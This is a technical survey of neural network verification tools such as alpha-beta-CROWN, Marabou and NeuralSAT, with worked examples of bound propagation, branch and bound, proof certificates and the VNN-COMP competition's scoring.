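# The leading neural network verifiers: alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou, NNV, nnenum, PyRAT and NeuralSAT

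## What do neural network verifiers prove, and who builds the leading ones?

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network and a statement about its behaviour, and either proves that the statement holds for every input in some region or returns an input for which it fails. The approach comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that mathematically proves properties of software and hardware. Verification matters most for networks whose mistakes could be dangerous, such as those that advise pilots or control robots. Even extensive testing leaves most of such a network's possible inputs unexamined.

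Six of the best-known verifiers are alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou, NNV, nnenum, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Their developers belong to a fairly small research community that meets every summer at the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) and compares its tools in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

### The verification problem

A neural network is a function f that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. A property, or specification, consists of an input region (often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input) and a condition on the output, usually a set of linear inequalities. The property holds if f(x) meets the condition for every x in the region.

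Verifiers answer this question by searching for a counterexample. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) define the problem as deciding whether some x satisfies the input specification while f(x) satisfies the output specification. For verification, the output specification describes the bad outputs. The answer "sat", short for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists and the property is false. "Unsat" means that none exists and the property is true, though newcomers often read the two answers the wrong way round.

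A much-used example comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which checked ten properties on a family of 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property is that "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone.

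For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. A network is locally robust on an image it classifies correctly if the correct class keeps the highest score whenever each pixel value changes by at most ε. A counterexample is an image altered within that limit on which another class scores at least as high. With ε = 1/255, a common choice, each colour value can move by one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A proof covers only that image and that ε.

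### A network small enough to check by hand

ReLU, the most common nonlinearity in the networks these tools check, is the function max(0, z). Three of them make up this network, which has one input and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 1/2), for x between −1 and 1.

The property is y > −0.6. Working through the cases gives the exact answer:

| Input | Formula for y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
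| −1 ≤ x ≤ −1/2 | −x | 1 down to 0.5 |
| −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 0 | −2x − 1/2 | 0.5 down to −0.5 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −1/2 | −0.5 |

The minimum is −0.5, so the property is true with 0.1 to spare.

Interval arithmetic, the automatic method that needs the least computation, fails to show this. It computes a range for each neuron and combines the ranges. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], and ReLU(x + 1/2) lies in [0, 1.5], so the smallest value these ranges allow for y is 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. That bound is correct but far too low to rule out values of y below −0.6. It is loose because interval arithmetic doesn't account for all three neurons sharing the same x. The third neuron reaches 1.5 only at x = 1, where the first neuron equals 1, not 0.

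### Proofs, attacks and wrong answers

Testing the example network at a million points without seeing an output below −0.5 would be decent evidence that there isn't one, but the network could still have a narrow dip between two test points. An adversarial attack searches for violations more efficiently. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. For example, if the property had been y > −0.4, testing x = 0.3 would have been enough to refute it. If the attack fails, a violation may still exist.

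Attacks sometimes miss counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe SoundnessBench, a set of test problems in which the alpha-beta-CROWN team planted counterexamples that projected gradient descent has difficulty finding. A tool that answers unsat on a problem with a planted counterexample is wrong.

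A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always proves or disproves the property given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, since its bound of −1.5 is correct but leaves the property undecided. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, takes a similar approach. It tries an attack, then computes somewhat better bounds than interval arithmetic, and answers "unknown" if neither succeeds. SobolBox, another entrant, estimates the output range from sampled and optimised points and answers unsat if that range contains no violation. On the example network this would give the right answer but not a proof, because the points it tries may miss the true extremes. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound".

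Soundness and completeness are theoretical properties of a method. A program that implements a sound method can still have bugs, and one that implements a complete method can still run out of time.

### Why the problem is hard

Each ReLU is in one of two states, either passing its input on unchanged or outputting zero. Once the state of every ReLU is known, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds its minimum quickly. Verification is hard because some neurons are unstable, meaning that their input can be negative or positive within the region. Each unstable neuron doubles the number of possible cases, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ cases. All three neurons in the example are unstable, which makes eight combinations, although only the three in the table above hold on more than a single point. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there would be more than 10⁹⁰ combinations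 if all were unstable.

No known method avoids this growth in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Their argument turns a classic NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false terms with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is 1 − q. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

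1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output layer adds up the clauses. Whoever can decide whether the output reaches the number of clauses has solved the formula.

Sälzer and Lange agreed with the conclusion but found two gaps in the proof. First, Katz and colleagues tried to restrict inputs to 0 and 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), for a very small ε, to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 1/2 both terms are zero, so that value is allowed. (Requiring the sum to equal ε would leave only 0 and 1.) Second, the proof claimed that solutions are quick to check, but a counterexample might in principle need numbers too long to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU and use linear programming to solve the linear problem that remains. Their repaired proof shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, since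 with a bounded number the problem takes only polynomial time, however many inputs there are. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

These are worst-case results. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues could ignore many of the ReLUs, and every tool below similarly depends on bounds tight enough to rule out many cases at once.

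### The groups and their tools

In the table, bound propagation means passing bounds through the network layer by layer, as interval arithmetic does, though usually with tighter linear bounds. Branch and bound splits an undecided problem into cases and bounds each one. SMT solving decides whether logical formulas over theories such as linear arithmetic have a solution. Zonotopes and star sets describe a set of points by a centre and some directions to move in. In a zonotope, the coefficient of each direction can take any value in [−1, 1] independently of the others, while a star set can impose linear constraints that relate the coefficients. Gurobi is a commercial optimisation solver.

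| Tool | People | Institution | Core method | Outside licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Huan Zhang, Kaidi Xu and collaborators | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (Zhang); City University of Hong Kong (Xu) | Linear bound propagation with branch and bound, on GPUs | Gurobi for some problems |
| Marabou | Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, Haoze Wu | Hebrew University of Jerusalem; Stanford; Amherst College | SMT solving | None; Gurobi optional |
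| NNV | Taylor Johnson | Vanderbilt University | Star sets | MATLAB |
| nnenum | Stanley Bak | Stony Brook University | Star sets, with several levels of approximation | None; Gurobi optional |
| PyRAT | Augustin Lemesle and colleagues | CEA-List, France | Zonotopes with branch and bound | Closed-source CEA licence, free for academic research |
| NeuralSAT | ThanhVu Nguyen, Hai Duong | George Mason University | SMT-style search combined with bound propagation | Gurobi |

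Some of these researchers have changed institutions. Xu left Drexel University in 2025, according to City University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kaidi XU*, and everyone on the alpha-beta-CROWN team for the 2026 competition was at Illinois. Katz was a postdoctoral researcher with Barrett at Stanford before joining the Hebrew University in 2018, according to his Young Academy of Europe profile. They kept working together after he moved, and Marabou began as a rewrite of their Reluplex program. Wu was still at Stanford when *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) described the current version.

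Marabou did not compete in 2026, but it remains in use. Isac (2026) taught it at a workshop that July in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*. Johnson's group entered both NNV and n2v, a Python successor to it, and Bak's group entered vibecheck alongside its older tool.

### How SAIV and VNN-COMP tie the groups together

SAIV brings together researchers from formal methods and artificial intelligence. The 2026 meeting took place in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July, alongside the main conference on computer-aided verification. Its organisers count it as the ninth meeting, while its publisher counts it as the third. The organisers seem to include FoMLAS and WOLVERINE, the two workshops that Giacobbe and Lukina (2026) name in *Preface* as SAIV's forerunners. VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020, and entrants can publish short papers about their tools in SAIV's proceedings.

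Each instance in the competition consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. The organisers run every tool on Amazon's cloud, and each team chooses among three machines of equal cost. One has 64 processor cores and no GPU, and the other two each have a GPU. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used the same GPU machine.

A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, whether sat or unsat, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets zero for a timeout or "unknown". There is no bonus for speed. Under these rules, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that its best tool gets 100 and the others are scored in proportion. If the best tool has 600 points and another has 450, the second gets 75. All benchmarks therefore have the same weight, whatever their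 size. In 2026 the cersyve benchmark had 12 instances and safeNLP had 1,080, so a single cersyve answer could change the total about 90 times as much as a safeNLP answer.

When tools disagree, the one that answered sat must supply its counterexample, and the organisers run that input through a reference program. Since 2026 the input has to lie exactly within the region. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample does not count against tools that answered unsat. An unsat answer needs no comparable evidence, and a false one is penalised only if some tool finds a counterexample, so the penalty protects less against unsound proofs than its size suggests.

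A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six benchmarks and 245 instances.

Developers of the competing tools also help run VNN-COMP. Its website lists Johnson and Bak as general chairs for 2026, Wu and Duong as report chairs and Nguyen as papers chair. Tool developers proposed at least 14 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven. A group presumably proposes networks that its own tool can load, which gives it an advantage when rival tools don't support a layer. The selection of instances is less obviously self-serving. For three of its image benchmarks, CIFAR100, TinyImageNet and ViT, the alpha-beta-CROWN team removed cases that a basic version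 of its own method could prove. The benchmarks, result files and scoring scripts are public, so outsiders can check the scoring, but developers of the ranked tools still choose most of the problems.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

All this depends on two common file formats, ONNX for the networks and VNN-LIB for the properties. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed a single network with one input and one output, and had no formal definition of its syntax or meaning, so different tools accepted slightly different files. Proposers worked around its limits by altering the networks. For example, to express a property that compares a network's output with its input, Bak and a colleague added a connection that carries the input values through to the output.

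Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out the new version, in which a query can involve several networks, or several copies of one. That makes it possible to state monotonicity directly. In the example network, y never rises as x increases. After a line with the version number, the query reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
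  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= U[0] 1.0)))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (< Y[0] V[0]))
```

The query is satisfiable if there are two inputs, the second at least as large as the first, where the second output is higher. No such pair exists, so the answer is unsat. Version 1.0 would have required merging two copies of the network into one file, and the verifier could not have reused one copy's bounds for the other. A related declaration covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Queries can also refer to values inside a network and to networks with several inputs, such as an image and data about it.

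Version 2.0 also requires each query to specify a number type, such as "real" in the query above. The type matters because computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, while many verifiers treat the numbers as exact. A proof about the exact function can then fail for the program that actually runs. With a type such as float32, the query is about the network as it runs, while "real" permits the verifier to ignore rounding. Every regular benchmark in 2026 came in both versions of the format, and four of the six extended ones came only in the new version.

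## How do alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT prove a property by bounding and splitting?

Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute a lower bound on the output over a set of inputs. If the bound is too low to settle the property, they split the set into cases and bound each one separately. Splitting is slow, so alpha-beta-CROWN first runs an attack and then bounds the whole set once (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). It splits only if neither step settles the problem. NeuralSAT uses much the same bounds, but when it rules out a case, it also records the reason and uses it to skip other cases.

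### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Interval arithmetic gave a bound of −1.5 on the example network because it treated the three neurons as unrelated. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which avoids this by expressing every bound as a linear function of the input instead of a single number. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies in [l, u], it uses two lines:

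αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the points on the ReLU's graph at z = l and z = u. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it at or below the ReLU. A stable ReLU is linear between l and u, so it needs no relaxation.

CROWN then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. To get a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until the function depends only on the input. It then minimises this function over the input box by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if its coefficient is negative. CROWN computes the ranges [l, u] in the same way, treating each neuron in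 turn as the output.

In the example network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 1/2), the first two ReLUs have positive weights and get the lower lines α₁x and −α₂x. The third has a negative weight. Its input ranges over [−1/2, 3/2], so its upper line is (3/4)(x + 1). Adding these up gives

y ≥ (α₁ − α₂ − 3/4)x − 3/4

With α₁ = α₂ = 0, the minimum is −1.5, at x = 1, which is no better than the bound from interval arithmetic. CROWN sets each slope by a rule that depends on the neuron's range. Here the first two neurons have the same range, [−1, 1], so any such rule gives them equal slopes, and the bound stays at −1.5.

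Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN more for speed and generality than for the tightest bound. It handled a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, and it also works with curved activation functions such as the sigmoid.

### Choosing the slopes

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) improved the bound by treating the slopes as adjustable parameters, a method now called α-CROWN. The method uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop adjusting the slopes at any point without losing soundness.

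In the example, both slopes start at zero and the minimum is at x = 1, where increasing α₁ raises the bound and increasing α₂ lowers it. The ascent therefore leaves α₂ at 0 and raises α₁ to 0.75, which makes the x term zero and the bound −0.75. No other slopes give a higher bound, because the formula equals −0.75 at x = 0 for any slopes. Proving the property requires a bound above −0.6, so it remains undecided.

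Earlier verifiers usually computed bounds with linear programming, which is hard to run on a GPU. When the neuron ranges are fixed, α-CROWN with the best slopes gives the same bounds as the linear program. In a deep network, its bounds can be tighter, because optimizing the slopes in early layers also tightens the ranges of later neurons, which the linear program keeps fixed.

### Splitting, and the multiplier β

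Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron and considers its two states separately. In the example, splitting on the first neuron gives the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. Suppose the verifier recomputes the neuron ranges in each case. For x ≥ 0, all three neurons are stable and y = x − (x + 1/2) = −1/2 exactly. For x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0, the second outputs −x, and the third has the range [−1/2, 1/2], with upper line (x + 1)/2. The bound is

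y ≥ −(3/2)x − 1/2

For x ≤ 0, the formula's lowest value is −1/2, which would be enough. But CROWN minimises over the original box, [−1, 1], and gets −2 at x = 1, which is outside this case. The verifier could shrink the box for a network this small, but in a deep network the condition usually concerns a neuron several layers in, and the inputs that satisfy it don't form a box.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beta-CROWN*, a 2021 paper, found a way to bring the condition into the bound. Since x ≤ 0 throughout the case, βx is never positive for β ≥ 0, and adding it to a valid lower bound gives another valid lower bound:

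y ≥ −(3/2)x − 1/2 + βx

With β = 3/2, the x terms cancel and the bound is −1/2 over the whole box. The bounds for both cases are now above −0.6, which proves the property. If the condition is that a neuron's input z is at least zero, the verifier subtracts βz instead. This is the method of Lagrange multipliers, and the verifier uses gradient ascent to find β together with the slopes α. For fixed neuron ranges, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with the same split conditions.

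Without β, the search can get stuck. Suppose it has set the first neuron to active and the other two to inactive. No input satisfies this, because x ≥ 0 contradicts x + 1/2 ≤ 0. Yet the remaining formula is y = x, whose minimum over the box is −1, and there are no neurons left to split. Xu and colleagues had to fall back on linear programming to detect such cases. With multipliers, the verifier can subtract (1 + t)x for the first condition and add t(x + 1/2) for the second, which turns the bound into t/2. The bound grows without limit as t does, which can only happen if no input satisfies the conditions. β-CROWN with branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks without a linear-programming solver.

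The whole calculation is arithmetic that GPUs do well, so thousands of cases can run at once. Wang and colleagues compared methods on 100 robustness properties of a small CIFAR-10 image classifier, with a limit of one hour per property. All three methods below choose which neurons to split by the same rule, BaBSR, which uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would raise the bound.

| Bounding method | Average time | Average number of cases | Timeouts |
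|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| α-CROWN, with linear programming as a fallback | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |

β-CROWN went through about 500 times as many cases as linear programming in a tenth of the time. The figures for the older methods came from their own developers, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

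### Cuts, other nonlinearities and clipping

Two extensions, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that relate several neurons. A good cutting plane can make splitting unnecessary. In the example, ReLU(x + 1/2) never exceeds ReLU(x) + 1/2. Substituting this into the network gives y ≥ ReLU(−x) − 1/2 ≥ −1/2, which proves the property in one step. Such inequalities are hard to find automatically. GCP-CROWN takes them from a mixed-integer programming solver, and BICCOS derives them from cases that branch and bound has already verified.

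GenBaB extends splitting to nonlinearities other than ReLU. The obvious place to split a ReLU is at zero, because it is linear on both sides. A sigmoid or a product of two values has no such point, so GenBaB has to choose one. The function is still curved on each side of the split, but linear bounds fit it more closely. Completeness is hard to guarantee for such functions.

The most recent of these extensions, *Clip-and-Verify*, addresses a shortcut in the tool. The worked example assumed that the verifier recomputes neuron ranges after each split, but Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain that existing implementations keep the initial ranges because recomputing them takes too long, for instance 10 seconds per case on one medium-sized network. With the initial ranges, the bound for x ≤ 0 in the example never gets above −0.75, whatever the value of β.

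Clip-and-Verify uses the split conditions to shrink the input box, then evaluates the neurons' saved linear bounds over the smaller box, which took 0.3 seconds on the same network. In the example, it would cut the box to [−1, 0] and recover the bound of −1/2. It can also discard inputs where the property is already proved. With zero slopes, the first bound in the example was −(3/4)x − 3/4, which is above −0.6 wherever x < −0.2, so only the inputs from −0.2 to 1 need further work.

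Zhou and colleagues ran the verifier with and without clipping on 200 CIFAR-100 problems from the 2024 competition, using the same hardware and keeping BICCOS on in both runs. Clipping raised the number of proved properties from 121 to 131. At most 168 were provable, so the improvement is useful but closes only about a fifth of the gap.

### Choosing which neuron to split

The order of splits can matter as much as the bounds. Suppose the verifier keeps the initial ranges in the example. Splitting the first neuron leaves a lower bound of −0.75 in both cases, so the verifier has twice as many cases and no better bound. Splitting the third neuron instead settles both cases. If it is active, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − x − 1/2, and lower lines with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 give a lower bound of −1/2. If it is inactive, y can't be negative.

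Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), alpha-beta-CROWN's standard rule for choosing splits, uses BaBSR to shortlist candidates, simulates one split on each, and picks the candidate whose split improves the bounds most. In tests by Wang and colleagues, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced β-CROWN's average time on the CIFAR-10 classifier from 226 to 118 seconds.

In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulate two successive splits instead of one. This takes more computation, so they do it only near the top of the search, where a bad choice matters most, and then return to the usual rule. They tested the idea in alpha-beta-CROWN and in Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors, and members of both teams worked on the paper.

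Alpha-beta-CROWN's version scores a split by how much the bounds tighten. Marabou's version counts the neurons that become stable in each case, a and b, and computes ab/(a + b + 1), which favours splits that stabilise neurons in both cases. In the example, if the verifier recomputes ranges, splitting the first neuron stabilises two others when x ≥ 0 and one when x ≤ 0, so it scores 0.5. Splitting the third stabilises none in one case and two in the other, so it scores 0. Marabou's version would therefore pick the first neuron, although splitting the third proves the property just as quickly.

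In alpha-beta-CROWN, lookahead made the proofs that needed branch and bound about 15 to 24% faster on average across six image classifiers, and raised the number of problems solved from 411 to 413. The results in Marabou varied more. On NAP, a set of 235 problems about patterns of neuron activity, combining lookahead with BaBSR raised the number solved from 30 to 47, but on several handwritten-digit networks lookahead made almost no difference. Marabou solved 47 NAP problems with a depth setting of 5 and 36 with 4, 6 or 8, so the improvement seems real but its size is partly luck. Lookahead also makes easy problems slower. One went from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, while a hard one fell from 538 to 66 seconds.

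Simulating a split can also show that one neuron's state implies another's. In the example, if the first neuron is active then so is the third, since x ≥ 0 makes x + 1/2 positive. A follow-up paper, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), uses lookahead to collect such implications and no longer uses it to choose splits.

### Proving that a controller is stable

Alpha-beta-CROWN can bound any function built from operations for which it has linear bounds, including multiplication, division and sines. Li and colleagues use this to verify control systems in which a neural network steers a robot or vehicle, by bounding a function that combines the network with a model of the physical system.

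Li and colleagues' main example is stability. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step, the system settles at the target. The verifier accepts only boxes as input regions, and V may well rise near the corners of the box, so they check a weaker condition at each state. Either V falls by a set fraction and the next state stays in the box, or V is at least some threshold ρ. This proves stability for every starting state in the box with V below ρ.

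Other uses in the tutorial include bounding the states a system can reach, proving that it never leaves a safe set (with barrier functions), proving that its trajectories converge towards one another (contraction), and choosing a sequence of control actions that minimizes an objective (model predictive control). Control problems often have only a few inputs, so the verifier usually splits the input box instead of the neurons. Even so, on one stability problem for a two-dimensional quadrotor, Zhou and colleagues report that the tool took 29 hours with clipping and reached the three-day limit without it.

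### NeuralSAT: learning from dead ends

Ordinary branch and bound doesn't use finished cases to shorten the rest of the search. Solvers for logical formulas have done this since the 1990s by storing the reason for every dead end. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) brought this idea to neural networks in NeuralSAT. DPLL(T) is the standard algorithm of SMT solvers. DPLL is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who devised the original search over true-or-false variables, and T stands for a theory, in this case linear arithmetic.

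NeuralSAT gives each ReLU a variable that is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a neuron that has no value yet, using FSB, and set it to active or inactive.
2. Apply the stored clauses to work out the values of other neurons.
3. Check by linear programming whether any input fits these values, and by bound propagation whether such an input could violate the property. If the new ranges make other neurons stable, set their values as well.
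4. If the answer to either check is no, trace the dead end back to the choices that caused it, store a clause that forbids their combination, and undo them.

The search returns unsat when it reaches a dead end and has no choices left to undo. It returns sat if it gives every neuron a value without reaching a dead end.

On the example network, suppose NeuralSAT first makes v₁ true, so that x > 0. Every output is then −1/2, which satisfies y > −0.6, so NeuralSAT stores the clause "not v₁". This clause forces v₁ to be false, so x ≤ 0. The bound there is again −1/2, and no choices remain. NeuralSAT returns unsat after two cases, the same number as branch and bound.

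Clauses begin to save work in larger networks, where they involve several neurons. In an example from Duong and colleagues, the search has made v₅ false at its third choice and v₁ true at its sixth. Together with the stored clauses, these two values force v₃ and v₄ both to be true, which another clause forbids. Combining the clauses gives a new one:

(not v₁) or v₅

NeuralSAT can now go straight back to its third choice, skipping the fourth and fifth, which had nothing to do with the problem, and set v₁ to false. The clause stays in force for the rest of the search and rules out every combination in which v₁ is true and v₅ is false, a quarter of the total. NeuralSAT also restarts occasionally with a different order of splits, keeping its clauses. On one difficult benchmark, clause learning and restarts together increased the number of solved problems by 53%.

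Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer later evaluated the whole tool in *NeuralSAT*, presented at the 2025 conference on computer-aided verification. They used 12 benchmarks from the 2024 competition, with 500 seconds per problem and the same machine for every tool. NeuralSAT proved 1,296 properties and refuted 981, almost the same as alpha-beta-CROWN's 1,298 and 982. (The paper gives the total number of properties as 2,058, which must be a mistake, since both tools solved more than that.) These results don't show how much the clauses contribute, because the tool now also uses attacks, input splitting and mixed-integer programming.

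Duong and colleagues emphasise that NeuralSAT needs no tuning, whereas the alpha-beta-CROWN team had adjusted an average of ten parameters per benchmark. With its default settings, alpha-beta-CROWN proved only 892 properties and refuted 954. Much of the drop from the tuned version comes from benchmarks on which the default version solved almost nothing. On one, it solved none of the 98 problems that the tuned version solved. The defaults were probably unsuitable for the networks in those benchmarks.

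This is an advantage of NeuralSAT for someone with a new network and no expertise in verification. But NeuralSAT also has settings, and its developers had these benchmarks available when they wrote the rules it uses to pick them. Two of its optimisations date from after the 2024 competition and produced their largest gains on three of that competition's benchmarks. A fairer test of the claim would use networks that neither team had seen.

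## How do Marabou, NNV, nnenum and PyRAT reach their answers?

Marabou treats verification as a search for values that satisfy a list of constraints. NNV and nnenum instead compute the set of outputs a network can produce and check whether any of them violates the property. PyRAT does this too, but with simpler sets that usually include some outputs the network can't produce. The methods overlap more than they used to. For example, Marabou now computes CROWN's bounds at every step of its search.

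### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou turns the network and the negated property into constraints. With b for a ReLU's input and f for its output, the example network becomes:

b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, b₃ = x + 1/2

y = f₁ + f₂ − f₃

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y ≤ −0.6

f₁ = ReLU(b₁), f₂ = ReLU(b₂), f₃ = ReLU(b₃)

Only the last line is nonlinear. The Simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, can handle the others, along with the constraints f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b. Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, extended Simplex to ReLUs by letting a ReLU's input and output disagree and repairing them later. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies the method to convolutional networks, Reluplex splits on a ReLU only when repairs fail, so splitting is often unnecessary.

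In the example, the solver might start with x = 0, f₁ = f₂ = 0 and f₃ = 0.7. Then y = −0.7, and all the linear constraints hold. But b₃ is 0.5, so f₃ should also be 0.5. Correcting f₃ raises y to −0.5, which is too high, and lowering y again violates some ReLU constraint. Because there is no counterexample, no series of repairs can work, and the solver eventually has to split.

Marabou 2.0 replaced these repairs with a procedure called DeepSoI, which adds up the errors in all the ReLU outputs and uses a partly random search to reduce the total. A total of zero means it has found a counterexample. In the example, the total can't fall below 0.1, because the true output is never below −0.5 and the errors have to bring it down to −0.6. When the search gets stuck, Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the most influence on the total.

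Wu and colleagues also changed how Marabou represents a split. For each ReLU with input b and output f, Marabou adds a variable a = f − b, which is never negative. Lowering the upper limit of a to 0 makes the neuron active, and lowering the upper limit of f to 0 makes it inactive. Because these splits add no equations, Simplex can keep its table of equations instead of rebuilding it. This reduced Simplex's running time by more than half.

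Marabou accepts arbitrary linear constraints and more than ten kinds of nonlinear ones, so people have used it on problems that don't fit the usual format. In one case, they checked whether users of Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that they couldn't for most of the job profiles examined and found counterexamples for some.

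### Proofs that another program can check

A sat answer comes with a counterexample that is easy to check, but trusting an unsat answer means trusting a large program that uses floating-point arithmetic and may have bugs. Proving all of Marabou correct would be nearly infeasible, so its developers had it produce a certificate for each unsat answer instead.

The certificates rely on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, then some weighted sum of them gives an obviously false statement, and the weights prove that there is no solution. In the case x ≤ 0 of the example, the relaxation in the previous section gave y ≥ −(3/2)x − 1/2. The weights are:

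| Weight | Constraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | y + (3/2)x ≥ −1/2 |
| 3/2 | −x ≥ 0 |
| 1 | −y ≥ 0.6 |
| Weighted sum | 0 ≥ 0.1 |

The weight 3/2 is the value β took earlier, but Marabou gets its weights from Simplex instead of gradient ascent. Checking the weights takes only multiplication and addition, even when finding them took a long search.

A full proof is a tree that records every split and has a set of weights for each final case. It also contains lemmas, which are bounds that follow from the behaviour of a ReLU. For example, if x ≤ 0, then b₃ ≤ 1/2, so f₃ ≤ 1/2. The bound on b₃ follows from the linear constraints, but the bound on f₃ needs a separate rule about ReLUs. With this lemma, Marabou can prove that y ≥ −1/2 without the sloping line in the table, because y = f₁ + f₂ − f₃ and both f₁ and f₂ are at least 0.

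Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that also uses floating-point numbers, so it could make mistakes too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote one that uses exact arithmetic, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025). Imandra is a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and they proved that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query has no solution. They tested it on 456 proofs about two small networks, with 32 and 137 ReLUs, and it accepted all of them. Marabou took about 5.5 seconds on average to verify each query. Its own checker then took at most a few hundredths of a second, while the Imandra checker took about 25 seconds, or 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as the verification. The researchers left out proofs over 5 MB and switched off the ReLU lemmas, whose rules they had not yet proved correct. Larger problems need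 those lemmas, so this assurance is limited to small networks so far.

Proofs can also get very large, and their size depends heavily on the number of splits, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Marabou also stores every lemma it learns, whether or not the proof needs it. In the case x ≤ 0, it would learn that the first neuron outputs 0 and that the second is active, but the argument above uses neither fact. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) work backwards from each contradiction, keep the lemmas it depends on and delete the rest. They then look for dependencies that aren't needed to derive the contradiction. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

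Much the same team built Picid, which combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a leading solver for true-or-false formulas. Picid learns clauses from dead ends, as NeuralSAT does, but it gets them from the proofs. The splits that a contradiction depends on become the clause. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, have it write its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so that people can check them with Carcara, an existing checker from another group. Carcara uses exact arithmetic, although nobody has formally verified it. The results on 180 ACAS Xu queries were:

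| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Average time to prove | Average time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, producing proofs | 84 | 40 | 647 s | 566 s |
| Picid | 98 | 41 | 256 s | 173 s |
| Picid, running in parallel | 109 | 45 | 147 s | 329 s |

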